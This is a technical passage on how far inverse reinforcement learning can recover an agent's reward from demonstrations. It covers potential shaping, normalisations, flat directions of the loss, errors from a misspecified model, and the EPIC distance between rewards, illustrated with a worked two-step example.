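In the two-step example, the agent can face three situations: x at step 1, and x or y at step 2. There are six rewards, three independent action probabilities and three potentials. With the original weights (2, 4), one possible choice of potentials is ψ₁(x) = −2, ψ₂(x) = 0 and ψ₂(y) = −4.

| Step and state | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
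| 1, x | a | 0 | 2 |
| 1, x | b | 0 | 0 |
| 2, x | a | 2 | 2 |
| 2, x | b | 0 | 0 |
| 2, y | a | 4 | 0 |
| 2, y | b | 0 | −4 |

Shaping lowers the soft value of y from 4.018 to 0.018. At step 1, action a is now worth 2 + 0.018 = 2.018 and b is worth ½(2.127 + 0.018) = 1.073. The gap between them is still 0.946, so the agent still takes b with probability 0.280. In y, the gap between the actions is still 4.

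The two rewards suggest quite different motives. Under the original reward, the agent heads for y because it can earn 4 there. Under the shaped reward, it can earn nothing in y, but it takes a at step 1 for an immediate reward of 2, then takes a again in y to avoid a penalty. Because both rewards give every action the same probability, even unlimited demonstrations in this environment wouldn't distinguish them.

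### Why the scale of the reward matters

With β fixed, doubling every reward changes what a soft-optimal agent does, although it doesn't change what an exactly optimal agent does. By the theorem, r and 2r share a soft-optimal policy only if their difference, r, is a shaping term. In that case r has the same policy as a reward of zero, and the agent chooses uniformly at random.

In the example, doubling the weights to (4, 8) lowers the probability of b at step 1 from 0.280 to 0.120, and halving them to (1, 2) raises it to 0.400. So how often an agent makes worse choices is evidence about how much reward it loses by making them. An exactly optimal agent never makes worse choices, so its behaviour lacks this evidence. If an agent always takes the same action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others explains its behaviour, whatever its true reward is.

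This evidence is only useful if the analyst knows β, since choices alone can't separate the scale of the reward from β.

### From econometrics to continuous states

Economists proved the theorem first, and Kang traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 proof for dynamic discrete choice models. Their result applies directly to inverse reinforcement learning because those models give the same choice probabilities as the soft-optimal policy. Cao and colleagues later proved the theorem for entropy-regularised decision processes with finitely many states and actions.

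Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it in 2026 to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In a continuous space, any single state may have probability zero, so changing the reward only there does not affect the data. They show that two rewards give the same policy in every state exactly when they differ by shaping, and the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by shaping plus any change confined to state-action pairs that the agent reaches with probability zero. These pairs are the same for every reward, because every soft-optimal agent keeps all actions possible. In the two-step example, the agent never starts in y, so demonstrations contain no evidence about rewards in y at step 1.

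### Shaping on observed transitions and shaping in expectation

Many papers credit potential shaping to Ng, Harada and Russell, who studied it in 1999 for a different purpose. They wanted to know when a designer can add to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. As Cao and colleagues recount, they let the reward depend on the state the agent actually reaches. With the signs used here, and without discounting, the added term is

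ψₜ(sₜ) − ψₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁).

Along any run, these terms cancel in pairs and leave ψ₁(s₁), so every run from the same starting state gains the same amount, whatever transitions occur. Shaping on observed transitions therefore preserves both optimal and soft-optimal policies under any dynamics.

The shaping theorem subtracts the expected potential of the next state instead. This gives an ordinary reward for a state and an action, but one calculated using the transition probabilities. If those probabilities change and the reward doesn't, the potentials no longer cancel.

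In the example, shaping on observed transitions adds 2 to the reward for reaching y after step 1 and subtracts 2 for reaching x. Shaping in expectation instead adds the average of these amounts under a fair coin, which is 2 for action a and 0 for action b. If the agent takes b, reaches y and then takes a, the original total is 4. The first kind of shaping lowers it to 2 and the second lowers it to 0. If b leads to x instead, the original total is 2. The first kind lowers it to 0 and the second leaves it at 2. Both kinds give the same total when averaged over the coin, so they produce the same policy as long as the coin is fair.

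Now keep each reward as it is and change the chance that b leads to y. The probability of taking b at step 1 becomes:

| Chance that b leads to y | Original reward | Shaped on observed transitions | Shaped in expectation under a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.527 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 0.9 | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.143 |

As b leads to y more often, it becomes more attractive under the original reward but less attractive under the reward shaped in expectation. The same failure affects exactly optimal agents. If b always leads to x, such an agent strictly prefers a under the original reward but is indifferent between a and b under the one shaped in expectation.

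Confusing the two notions leads to mistakes about what each result proves. The 1999 result guarantees that one kind of addition to the reward is safe in every environment, but, as Cao and colleagues point out, it doesn't identify every reward consistent with a given policy in a given environment. The shaping theorem does, but its guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

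Skalse and Abate let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state. Under a fixed transition law, this adds no generality, because averaging R over the next state gives a reward r(s, a) with the same expected return for every policy. Cao and colleagues therefore work only with r(s, a). Skalse and Abate point out that the two rewards are equivalent only under that transition law, so an analysis of r(s, a) misses part of the ambiguity in the reward.

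The missing part is easy to write down. Add any function h(s, a, s′) whose average over the next state is zero for every state and action:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s, a, s′) = 0.

This leaves r(s, a), and therefore behaviour, unchanged. If an action has m possible next states, m − 1 of the values of h for that action can be chosen freely, in addition to the freedom from potential shaping. The reward for transitions that never happen can take any value.

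For example, suppose we add 10 to the reward when b leads to y and subtract 10 when b leads to x. If the two outcomes are equally likely, b's average reward doesn't change. If the dynamics change so that b leads to y nine times out of ten, the modification adds 8 to b's average reward, and the agent takes b more than 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent. Shaping on observed transitions can't cause this, because the shaping terms cancel along every run.

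Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is harmless for the standard models of behaviour if the analyst uses the learnt reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but that good results are not guaranteed in a new environment. They also prove that even small errors in the assumed discount factor or transition law can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Watching the same reward in a second environment

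If a change of environment separates rewards that looked alike, then observing behaviour after such a change can help to identify the reward. In the example, let R be the reward of a minus the reward of b at step 1, and let D be the soft value of y minus that of x at step 2. With a fair coin, the agent's log-odds of choosing a over b are

R + ½D = 0.946.

One equation can't determine both R and D, and both the original reward (R = 0, D = 1.891) and the shaped one (R = 2, D = −2.109) satisfy it. If the analyst also sees the agent act where b leads to y with probability 0.9, and finds log-odds of 0.189, then R + 0.1D = 0.189. The only solution to both equations is R = 0 and D = 1.891. The choices at step 2 determine the differences between actions in x and y. Only one constant for each time step remains undetermined.

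A different discount factor also works, because it changes the weight on D. With γ = 0.5 and a fair coin, the second equation would be R + ¼D = 0.473.

Cao and colleagues give the general condition for discounted problems without a final step. Let the two environments have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition laws P and P̃. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equations

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for all s and a,

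hold only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to a constant. To see why, suppose that r and r′ both explain both policies. By the shaping theorem in the first environment, r′ − r equals the left-hand side for some w. By the same theorem in the second, it equals the right-hand side for some w̃. One of the two functions is constant, so r′ − r is constant as well.

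There are nk equations for 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions affect the transitions in enough different ways. It fails completely if the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. Such an agent has no reason to consider the future, so it behaves identically under every discount factor, and observing it under a second one adds no information.

Cao and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions, β = 1 and randomly generated rewards and transitions. They gave the program the exact policy for γ = 0.95 and fitted the reward and values by gradient descent from six random starting points. The fitted policies had errors of the order of 0.0001, but the fitted rewards were wrong. This fits the count above, since the policy has only 40 independent numbers and there are 50 rewards to determine. When they added the exact policy for γ = 0.25, which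 gives another 40 numbers, the program recovered the reward up to a constant each time. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before, and Cao and colleagues attribute them to the optimiser.

The simulation confirms the theorem but shows little about real data, because the program received exact policies and transition probabilities. With estimated policies, two similar environments may be of little use. In the two-step example, D is the difference between the two log-odds divided by the difference between the two coins' chances of avoiding y. That divisor was 0.4 above. If the second coin led to y with probability 0.55, the divisor would be 0.05, and an error of 0.05 in one of the log-odds would produce an error of 1 in D. Estimating the log-odds under the fair coin with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 2,000 runs. Cao and colleagues suggest checking for this problem in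 general by examining the singular values of the linear system.

The method also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. The data can sometimes contradict this assumption, because there may be no single reward that explains both policies. This could happen with a driver who values time differently at work and on holiday. If the equations have no solution, either the reward changed or some other part of the model is wrong.

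### Rewards that don't change over time

Restricting the rewards in advance can also shrink the class, for example by requiring the reward for a state and an action to be the same at every step. As the final step approaches, an agent has fewer steps left to consider, so observing it at different times resembles observing several agents with different horizons. Kim and colleagues used this in 2021 for deterministic transitions, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions.

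For deterministic transitions, an easily checked sufficient condition is that the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves. Any horizon of at least d + 1 steps then determines the reward up to a constant, provided the reward at the end of the run is known and every action probability is observed at every step. The restriction doesn't help if the states fall into two groups that the agent must alternate between, because raising the reward in one group and lowering it in the other changes the total by the same amount on every run from a given start.

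In the two-step example, this restriction leads to the wrong answer because it rules out the original reward, under which choosing a in x is rewarded only at step 2. The log-odds of a in x at step 2 are 2. If the reward can't change over time, a must also earn 2 more than b at step 1, so R = 2 and D = −2.109, the values for the shaped reward above. The restriction makes the answer unique and the fit perfect, but the inferred reward is wrong if the true reward changes over time.

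### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose instead that the reward doesn't depend on the action. Two such rewards can produce the same behaviour only if their difference, ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′), doesn't depend on the action either. The expected potential of the next state must then be the same for every action. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ψ with this property.

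For deterministic transitions, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one move from a common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. For example, suppose a ship must move to a neighbouring square of a grid at every step, and the squares are coloured like a chessboard. Each move changes the colour of the ship's square, so the links never join squares of different colours. Adding c to the reward of black squares and subtracting γc from that of white ones then leaves the ship's behaviour unchanged. If the ship can also stay where it is, the two colours become linked and the reward is unique up to a constant.

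A policy chosen at random usually has no state-only reward that explains it, so the data can contradict this restriction, as they do in the two-step example. Step 2 is the last step, so a state-only reward would make the agent choose a and b equally often there, but in y it chooses a 98 per cent of the time.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also relies on state-only rewards. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the model's. The classifier's score is the sum of a state-only reward and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that at the ideal solution the score equals log π, which the analyst could have obtained from the action frequencies. Separating the reward from the shaping term correctly requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, sufficiently connected states and training that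 reaches the exact solution. Kang argues that if any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

### An action of known reward

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang explains that in John Rust's model of bus maintenance, this action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model specification. Magnac and Thesmar proved that such an assumption is enough to determine every other reward.

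The shaping theorem gives a short proof. Suppose two rewards explain the same behaviour and agree on the known action a₀. Their difference for that action is zero, so

ψₜ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) ψₜ₊₁(s′).

ψ is zero after the last step, and therefore also at the last step, at the step before, and so on back to the start. The two rewards are therefore identical and do not differ even by a constant.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. Every policy has a reward that satisfies it, so demonstrations from one environment can't disprove it. But it can make predictions about other environments wrong. Suppose the shaped reward is the true one, and the analyst assumes that b always earns zero. The estimate is then the original reward with weights (2, 4). For a coin that leads to y with probability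 0.9, the analyst predicts that the agent will take b 45 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 14 per cent. The assumption therefore needs evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as an invoice for the engine.

### Linear rewards and the kernel of the Hessian

Restricting the reward to the linear form θ·φ leaves fewer rewards that produce the same behaviour, because most shaping terms aren't linear combinations of the chosen features. A flat direction is a vector ξ we can add to θ without changing behaviour. By the theorem, ξ is flat exactly when the reward ξ·φ is a shaping term, at least on the states and actions the agent can reach.

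Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect this to the curvature of the dual loss. From the earlier formula for the Hessian,

ξᵀ ∇²D(θ) ξ = (1/β) Σₜ E[(ξ·Aₜ)²],

where Aₜ is the feature advantage. This is zero only if ξ·Aₜ is zero for every reachable state and action. Since Aₜ = Fₜ − Gₜ, and Fₜ is φ plus the expected Gₜ₊₁ of the next state, it follows that

ξ·φ(s, a) = ξ·Gₜ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ·Gₜ₊₁(s′).

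The right-hand side is a shaping term with potential ξ·G. Conversely, under a shaping term, all actions in a given state have the same value under every policy, so its advantage is zero. The flat directions therefore form the kernel of the Hessian, the set of vectors it maps to zero.

Whether ξ·φ is a shaping term depends on the features and the transitions but not on θ, so the Hessian has the same kernel at every θ. An analyst can find every flat direction by computing the Hessian once, for example at θ = 0. A direction that is nearly flat at one θ can be more curved at another, because the curvature outside the kernel depends on θ.

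The example has no flat directions with its two original features, because a shaping term at step 2 must be the same for both actions and the features are nonzero only for a. Suppose we add a third feature for taking a at step 1 and a fourth for being in y at step 2. With original weights (2, 4) and zero weight on the new features, the advantages of the third and fourth features at step 1 are 0.280 and 0.140 for action a, and −0.720 and −0.360 for b. The third feature's advantage is always twice the fourth's. Raising the third weight by 1 and lowering the fourth by 2 therefore leaves the policy unchanged, so demonstrations determine only twice the third weight plus the fourth.

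Even a small set of natural features can leave the log-likelihood with several flat directions. Cao and colleagues study an agent that controls a single number, with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward with six coefficients. The agent's policy is a Gaussian whose mean is linear in the state, so it has only three parameters (slope, intercept and variance). This leaves three reward coefficients free, including the constant. Observing a second agent with the same reward and dynamics but a different discount factor determines all but the constant.

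A positive definite Hessian shows that only one θ in the class fits the behaviour, but not that the class contains the true reward. If the agent in the example has the shaped reward, the original two features still reproduce its behaviour exactly, and the estimate converges to (2, 4) as the data grow. Widening the feature set to include the shaped reward would also introduce the flat direction. The data would then determine only a line of equally good estimates, and the algorithm's starting point or penalty would determine which one it returns.

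## Which of the equivalent rewards the estimate ends at

Demonstrations from one environment can at best narrow the reward to a shaping class, a set of rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The starting point, the penalty or a rule that the analyst imposes determines which member of the class a program returns.

### The limit as the data grow

Let Δ = φ̂ − φ(πᴱ) be the sampling error in the demonstrated features, and let D be the dual loss computed with the exact features φ(πᴱ). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the dual loss for a sample as

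D̂(θ) = D(θ) − θ·Δ.

Sampling error only adds a linear term to the loss, and that term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If D has a unique minimum, the estimate converges to it. The best-fitting reward under the log loss has the same limit, because the expected log loss is D/β.

Minimising D gives the behaviour closest to the demonstrator's in trajectory KL divergence. In a well-specified problem, this is the demonstrator's own behaviour, so by the shaping theorem the estimated reward ends up in the true reward's shaping class. In a misspecified problem, the estimate converges to the shaping class whose behaviour is closest to the demonstrator's.

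The nearest class is unique. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ both minimise D. Since D is convex, it is constant on the segment between them and has no curvature in the direction θ₂ − θ₁. This direction is therefore flat, so the two rewards give the same policy.

In a misspecified version of the example, the two-step agent with weights (2, 4) and β = 1 gets an extra reward of 1 for taking a at step 1, but the analyst doesn't know this and fits only the original two features. With unlimited data, the estimate is about (1.13, 4.94).

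| | Demonstrator | Nearest fitted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes b at step 1 | 0.125 | 0.146 |
| Takes a in x at step 2 | 0.881 | 0.756 |
| Takes a in y at step 2 | 0.982 | 0.993 |

The model has no term that rewards a at step 1 directly, so the fitted reward accounts for the demonstrator's preference for a by making y more valuable and x less valuable. The fit is worst in x because the divergence weights each state by how often the demonstrator visits it, and the demonstrator reaches x in only 6 per cent of runs. The trajectory KL divergence is only 0.010, so the policies are hard to tell apart using a few dozen runs, but the fitted difference between θy and θx is almost twice the true difference.

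In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) obtain a similar limit for a single long record of behaviour. They fit a policy by maximum likelihood, and as the record grows, the loss converges to a constant plus the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the fitted ones, with each state weighted by its long-run frequency.

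### What gradient descent leaves unchanged

Moving θ along a flat direction ξ doesn't change the probability of any recorded action, so the gradient of the log loss has no component along ξ for any sample.

The gradient of the expected dual loss has none either. Since ξ·φ is a shaping term with some potential ψ, its expected total is the average of ψ₁(s₁) under every policy. Hence

ξ·(φ(π_θ) − φ(πᴱ)) = 0.

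The gradient has no component along a flat direction ξ, so gradient descent never changes the component of θ along ξ. If minimisers exist, they differ only by flat directions, and exactly one has no flat component. By Pythagoras's theorem, this minimiser is also the shortest. Gradient descent on the expected dual loss converges to this minimiser when started from zero with a safe step size.

In the four-feature version of the example, the data determine only the sum of twice the third weight (for taking a at step 1) plus the fourth (for being in y at step 2), not the two weights separately. If the true weights are (2, 4, 1, 0), this sum is 2. Gradient descent from zero ends at (2, 4, 0.8, 0.4), which splits the extra reward between the action and the state. Starting from (0, 0, 0, 2), it ends at (2, 4, 0, 2), which assigns all the extra reward to being in y.

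Both estimates reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but their predictions differ if the coin changes so that b leads to y nine times out of ten. The true agent would then take b 23 per cent of the time. The first estimate predicts 26 per cent and the second 40 per cent.

The shortest solution also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the analyst records being in y as 10 instead of 1. Gradient descent from zero then assigns a reward of 0.04 to action a and 1.92 to y, and the prediction for the new coin rises from 26 to 40 per cent. Optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately are not guaranteed to reach the shortest solution. In the original units, gradient descent always changes the third weight twice as fast as the fourth, but a method that made the two steps equal would end with both weights at 2/3. With a neural-network reward, no fixed set of directions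 in parameter space corresponds to shaping, so the network's architecture also affects which of the equivalent rewards the estimate ends at.

### Choosing a representative on purpose

An analyst who only wants to compare policies in the demonstrator's environment can use β log π, because the choice among equivalent rewards doesn't affect the comparison. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan et al., 2025, revised version) proves that all rewards in a shaping class give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

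The table compares four choices of reward for the agent with original weights (2, 4). All four give the same policy under the fair coin. The last row gives the predicted probability of b at step 1 if b leads to y with probability 0.9.

| Step and state | Action | β log π | b earns zero | Smallest norm | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, x | a | −0.33 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 1, x | b | −1.27 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.55 |
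| 2, x | a | −0.13 | 2 | 0.94 | −0.31 |
| 2, x | b | −2.13 | 0 | −1.06 | −2.31 |
| 2, y | a | −0.02 | 4 | 2.06 | 0.16 |
| 2, y | b | −4.02 | 0 | −1.94 | −3.84 |
| Prediction for the new coin | b | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The myopic reward β log π can be computed from the fitted policy without any further choices. But its soft value is zero in every state under any transition probabilities, so where an action leads has no effect on what the modelled agent does. This reward therefore predicts that the demonstrator will keep the same action probabilities in every new environment. That could be right if the demonstrator is acting out of habit, but it is a poor assumption if they are trying to reach a destination.

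Setting the reward of b to zero is one of the normalisations that van der Laan and colleagues use. In their framework, the reference action can also vary with the state, or the analyst can fix the value of the reference policy instead of its reward. In medicine, for example, an analyst could set the value of standard care from historical outcomes. The analyst can switch normalisations without fitting the behaviour again.

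The third reward has the smallest sum of squares over the six entries. Gradient descent from zero would reach it if every entry had its own weight and the features were exact. Adding a penalty (c/2)‖θ‖² and letting c approach zero leads to the same reward from any starting point. With a fixed positive c, the penalty also shrinks the weights that the data determine, so the modelled agent acts more randomly than the demonstrator.

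A penalty on the sum of absolute weights favours rewards that use few features. In the four-feature example, a very small penalty would select (2, 4, 1, 0), because one unit on the third weight has the same effect as two on the fourth. It would select the same weights even if the true weights were (2, 4, 0, 2).

Belomestny and colleagues also minimise a sum of squares, but weight each state and action by how often the demonstrator produces it. For discounted rewards without a final step, their representative minimises the demonstrator's long-run average of

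(β log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′))²

over functions f of the state. The discount factor guarantees a unique solution, because f minus its discounted expected next value has a root-mean-square size of at least 1 − γ times that of f. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the two-step process. The average squared reward per run, summed over both steps, is 14.0 for the original reward, 0.86 for β log π and 0.47 for the least-squares reward.

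The least-squares choice is an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen a vector. So if the transitions and the demonstrator's state frequencies are known, the reward's root-mean-square error is no larger than that of the estimated β log π. The error bound for a reference-policy normalisation, by contrast, grows when the demonstrator rarely takes the reference actions.

Stability doesn't make the least-squares reward more likely to be the true one. Belomestny and colleagues present it as a canonical member of the class, and say that it doesn't remove the ambiguity without an additional criterion. Because the weights come from the demonstrator's visits, the least-squares reward can differ between two environments even when the demonstrator and their true reward are the same.

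### When the weights grow without bound

All of this assumes that the loss has a minimum. To check, look at how the loss behaves far from the origin. For a direction d, let m(d) be the largest expected total reward that any policy can earn under the reward d·φ, without an entropy bonus. Causal entropy lies between zero and T log k, where k is the number of actions. The dual loss at θ = td, for t > 0, therefore satisfies

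t(m(d) − d·φ̂) ≤ D̂(td) ≤ t(m(d) − d·φ̂) + βT log k.

If m(d) exceeds d·φ̂, the loss eventually rises in direction d. If this holds for every direction except those along which the loss is constant, a minimum exists.

No finite minimiser exists when the demonstrator is exactly optimal for some reward w·φ, unless w is flat, meaning that every policy earns the same under it. No policy can earn more than the demonstrator under that reward, so the maximum m(w) equals w·φ̂ when φ̂ matches the demonstrator's expected features exactly. A finite minimiser would produce a policy that gives every action positive probability, and such a policy can earn the maximum only if all actions are equally good, which makes w flat. Otherwise the weights grow for as long as the optimiser runs.

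The same problem occurs in logistic regression, which predicts a two-way outcome from a weighted sum of features. If some weighting separates the outcomes perfectly, scaling it up always improves the fit. If the demonstrator always takes a in y, the loss from that choice at β = 1 is log(1 + exp(−θ)), which approaches zero as θ grows but never reaches it. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on this loss from θ = 0 reaches about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. Neither number measures the strength of the demonstrator's preference, because the estimate keeps growing until the program stops.

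This can happen even when the demonstrator is imperfect. The agent with θy = 4 sometimes takes b in y, but it never does so in 16 per cent of samples with 100 visits to y.

Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to assign a low but positive probability to an action that the demonstrator never takes. This is usually adequate for predicting behaviour. The size of the reward then depends on how low a probability the algorithm allows.

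Several remedies give a finite answer:

- If the analyst restricts the weights to a ball, the estimate ends on its surface, so the chosen radius determines the scale.
- A squared penalty on θ gives an estimate of 3.4 in this example if c = 0.01 and 5.2 if c = 0.001.
- Belomestny and colleagues assume that every policy in the fitted class gives each action at least some probability α, which keeps β log π between β log α and zero.

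None of these recovers the missing information. An analyst who needs the scale has to find situations where the demonstrator's choices vary, such as choices between options that are closer in value.

### When no policy can match the sample

If m(d) is smaller than d·φ̂, the sample scores higher under d·φ than any policy could on average, and the dual loss falls to minus infinity. With random transitions, this can happen along a shaping direction, and the reward then diverges while the behaviour stays the same.

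Add to any reward a shaping term with potential ψ. The optimal entropy-regularised value rises by the average of ψ₁(s₁). The total reward of a recorded run rises by

ψ₁(s₁) + Σₜ [ψₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Σ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) ψₜ₊₁(s′)].

With a fixed starting state, the dual loss of the run therefore falls by the sum of the bracketed terms. In the two-step example, suppose the agent starts in x, takes b, reaches y and takes a. The only nonzero bracket is ψ(y) − ½ψ(x) − ½ψ(y), where ψ refers to step 2, so the dual loss changes by

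−(ψ(y) − ψ(x))/2.

If the reward table is unrestricted, the analyst can make ψ(y) − ψ(x) arbitrarily large. For example, the loss falls by c if the analyst adds 2c to both rewards in y and, at step 1, subtracts 2c from the reward for a and c from the reward for b. The modelled agent still makes the same choices, because the larger rewards in y offset the penalties at step 1. The recorded run gains c overall because it reached y after b, which no policy can guarantee.

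More data make the slope gentler but rarely remove it. In the earlier sample of 100 runs, b led to y 16 times and to x 12 times, so the loss changes by −0.02 per unit of ψ(y) − ψ(x). The loss would be constant only if the 28 tosses split evenly, which happens 15 per cent of the time. With many random transitions, they are very unlikely to all balance exactly.

An unrestricted table isn't necessary either, because the four features above already contain this shaping direction. On the 100-run sample, each gradient step moves the third and fourth weights along it in the ratio −1 to 2. After 3,000 steps with a step size of 1/3, the weight for taking a at step 1 has moved by −8 and the weight for being in y by +16. This drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the weights in the logistic example grow only logarithmically.

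The drift does not harm imitation under the fair coin. But suppose the true weights are (2, 4, 0, 0), the estimate is right apart from the drift, and the chance that b leads to y rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The true agent would then take b 30 per cent of the time, but the drifted reward predicts 49 per cent.

An analyst can remove the problem by computing the flat directions from the Hessian and deleting those components from every gradient. A normalisation such as a known reward for b also works, because it leaves no shaping terms in the class, and the loss stays convex because the constraint is linear. A third option is to compute the demonstrated features from estimated action probabilities and the known transitions, which ensures that they are always attainable. The log loss also avoids the problem, since it never falls below zero and is constant along shaping directions, but it may be nonconvex.

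A squared penalty limits the drift but doesn't eliminate it. In the 100-run sample, the drift in the last two weights settles at (−0.8, 1.6) for c = 0.01 and at (−8, 16) for c = 0.001. The typical slope falls like 1/√n as the sample grows, so the drift disappears only if c shrinks more slowly than that.

### Errors in the assumed model of behaviour

A good fit can't show that the model of behaviour is right, because an unrestricted reward class can fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. Van der Laan and colleagues note that if the demonstrator doesn't choose as the model assumes, the normalised reward is still well defined but may differ from the demonstrator's actual reward.

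Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model are harmless. They call a model robust to an error if, when the behaviour departs from the model in that way, every reward that fits the behaviour under the model still ranks all policies as the true reward does. This is weaker than requiring the fitted reward to stay in the true reward's shaping class, because multiplying a reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking.

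For the maximum causal entropy model, a wrong temperature is provably the only error that still leaves the estimated reward ranking policies correctly. If an agent with weights (2, 4) acts at β = 2 and the analyst assumes β = 1, the estimate converges to (1, 2). This reward ranks policies correctly, but it lies outside the true reward's shaping class because the two rewards produce different behaviour at any given temperature. The result holds even if the true temperature depends on the agent's reward.

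The temperature does have to be the same in every state. Suppose the agent acts at β = 2 in y and β = 1 in x, but the analyst assumes β = 1 in both. The analyst would conclude that a earns 2 more than b in both states, although the real advantage in y is 4. A mistake in y would then seem no worse than one in x.

The older model that draws noisy choices from hard-maximum values has the same tolerance for a wrong temperature. If the analyst only wants the correct optimal policies, it also tolerates any demonstrator who gives every action positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. Skalse and Abate found no comparably simple condition for the maximum causal entropy model, because a soft-optimal agent may prefer a worse action that leads to more options.

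The two models can disagree about which action is best, as a small example shows. Action a has a reward of 0.3 and leads to a state where both actions have a reward of 0. Action b has a reward of 0 and leads to a state where one action has a reward of 0 and the other −10. An agent of the older type, at a temperature of 1, takes a 57 per cent of the time. The maximum causal entropy model adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the value of the state after a, because a soft-optimal agent gains entropy by choosing between two equally good actions there. The reward it infers from the same 57 per cent is therefore 0.39 lower for a than for b. An optimal agent with the inferred reward would take b, although a is better under the true reward.

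Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Recall that the agent's log-odds of a over b at step 1 are R + ½D_V = 0.946, where R is the immediate advantage of a and D_V is the soft value of y minus that of x. An analyst who thinks b leads to y with probability 0.55 instead looks for rewards that satisfy

R + 0.45 D_V = 0.946.

An analyst who models the coin correctly but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 1 gets the same equation. Under the true coin and no discounting, any reward that satisfies this equation gives log-odds of 0.946 + 0.05 D_V for a over b. If the analyst sets the reward of b to zero, D_V is 1.891 and the predicted probability that the agent chooses b is 0.261, close to the true 0.280. But the equation also allows D_V = −40, with a large immediate reward for a, which gives a predicted probability of 0.742.

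The size of the potential thus multiplies a small error in the dynamics, and the behaviour does not limit that size. Skalse and Abate prove the general result using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically. They describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal. They show that for any error in the transitions, however small, no bound below 0.5 on this distance can hold for every reward that fits. The same is true for an error in the discount factor, provided that actions affect the next state.

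These theorems concern the worst case over all rewards, so they don't imply that a small error usually does great damage. A justified normalisation or a restricted reward class can exclude the extreme cases, as it did for D_V = −40. A penalty keeps the estimate small, but the demonstrator's true reward may still contain a large potential.

Skalse and Abate also consider a demonstrator whose action probabilities differ slightly from the model's, either because the model is wrong or because the analyst estimated them from a sample. They prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees that the inferred reward will then be close to the true one. The proof relies on rewards close to zero. If a is worth 0.004 more than b at β = 1, the agent chooses a over b 50.1 per cent of the time, and an analyst who records 49.9 per cent infers the opposite preference. They consider such nearly indifferent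 agents unlikely, and suggest excluding them by requiring a minimum size for the reward.

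## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, the analyst chooses a reward, computes how an agent with that reward would behave, and gives the estimator only the resulting behaviour. The analyst can then compare the estimate with the reward that produced the data, which is impossible with records of real people. Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, so the measure of error must allow for this.

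### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The Euclidean distance between two reward tables is a poor measure of how good an estimate is, because it can rate an estimate that explains the demonstrations perfectly as worse than a reward of zero everywhere. In the two-step example, the original reward with weights (2, 4) and the shaped reward that penalises b in y produce the same behaviour but are 6 apart. The original reward is only 4.5 away from the zero reward, under which the agent chooses at random.

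Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are independent draws from a fixed distribution over states, and A is a draw from a fixed distribution over actions. The distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their canonical forms over such draws. This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) builds a training penalty from the same distance.

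Shaping has no effect because the expectation cancels it. Suppose we add ψ(s) − γψ(s′) to R, and m is the average of ψ(S). The three terms in the expectation then change by γψ(s′) − γ²m, −ψ(s) + γm and −γm + γ²m. These changes sum to γψ(s′) − ψ(s), which cancels the shaping term. Correlation is also unaffected by added constants and positive rescaling. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, EPIC gave distance zero to equivalent rewards that the paper's two baseline measures wrongly treated as different. The distance from a learned reward to the true one also predicted how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform, even in unseen environments.

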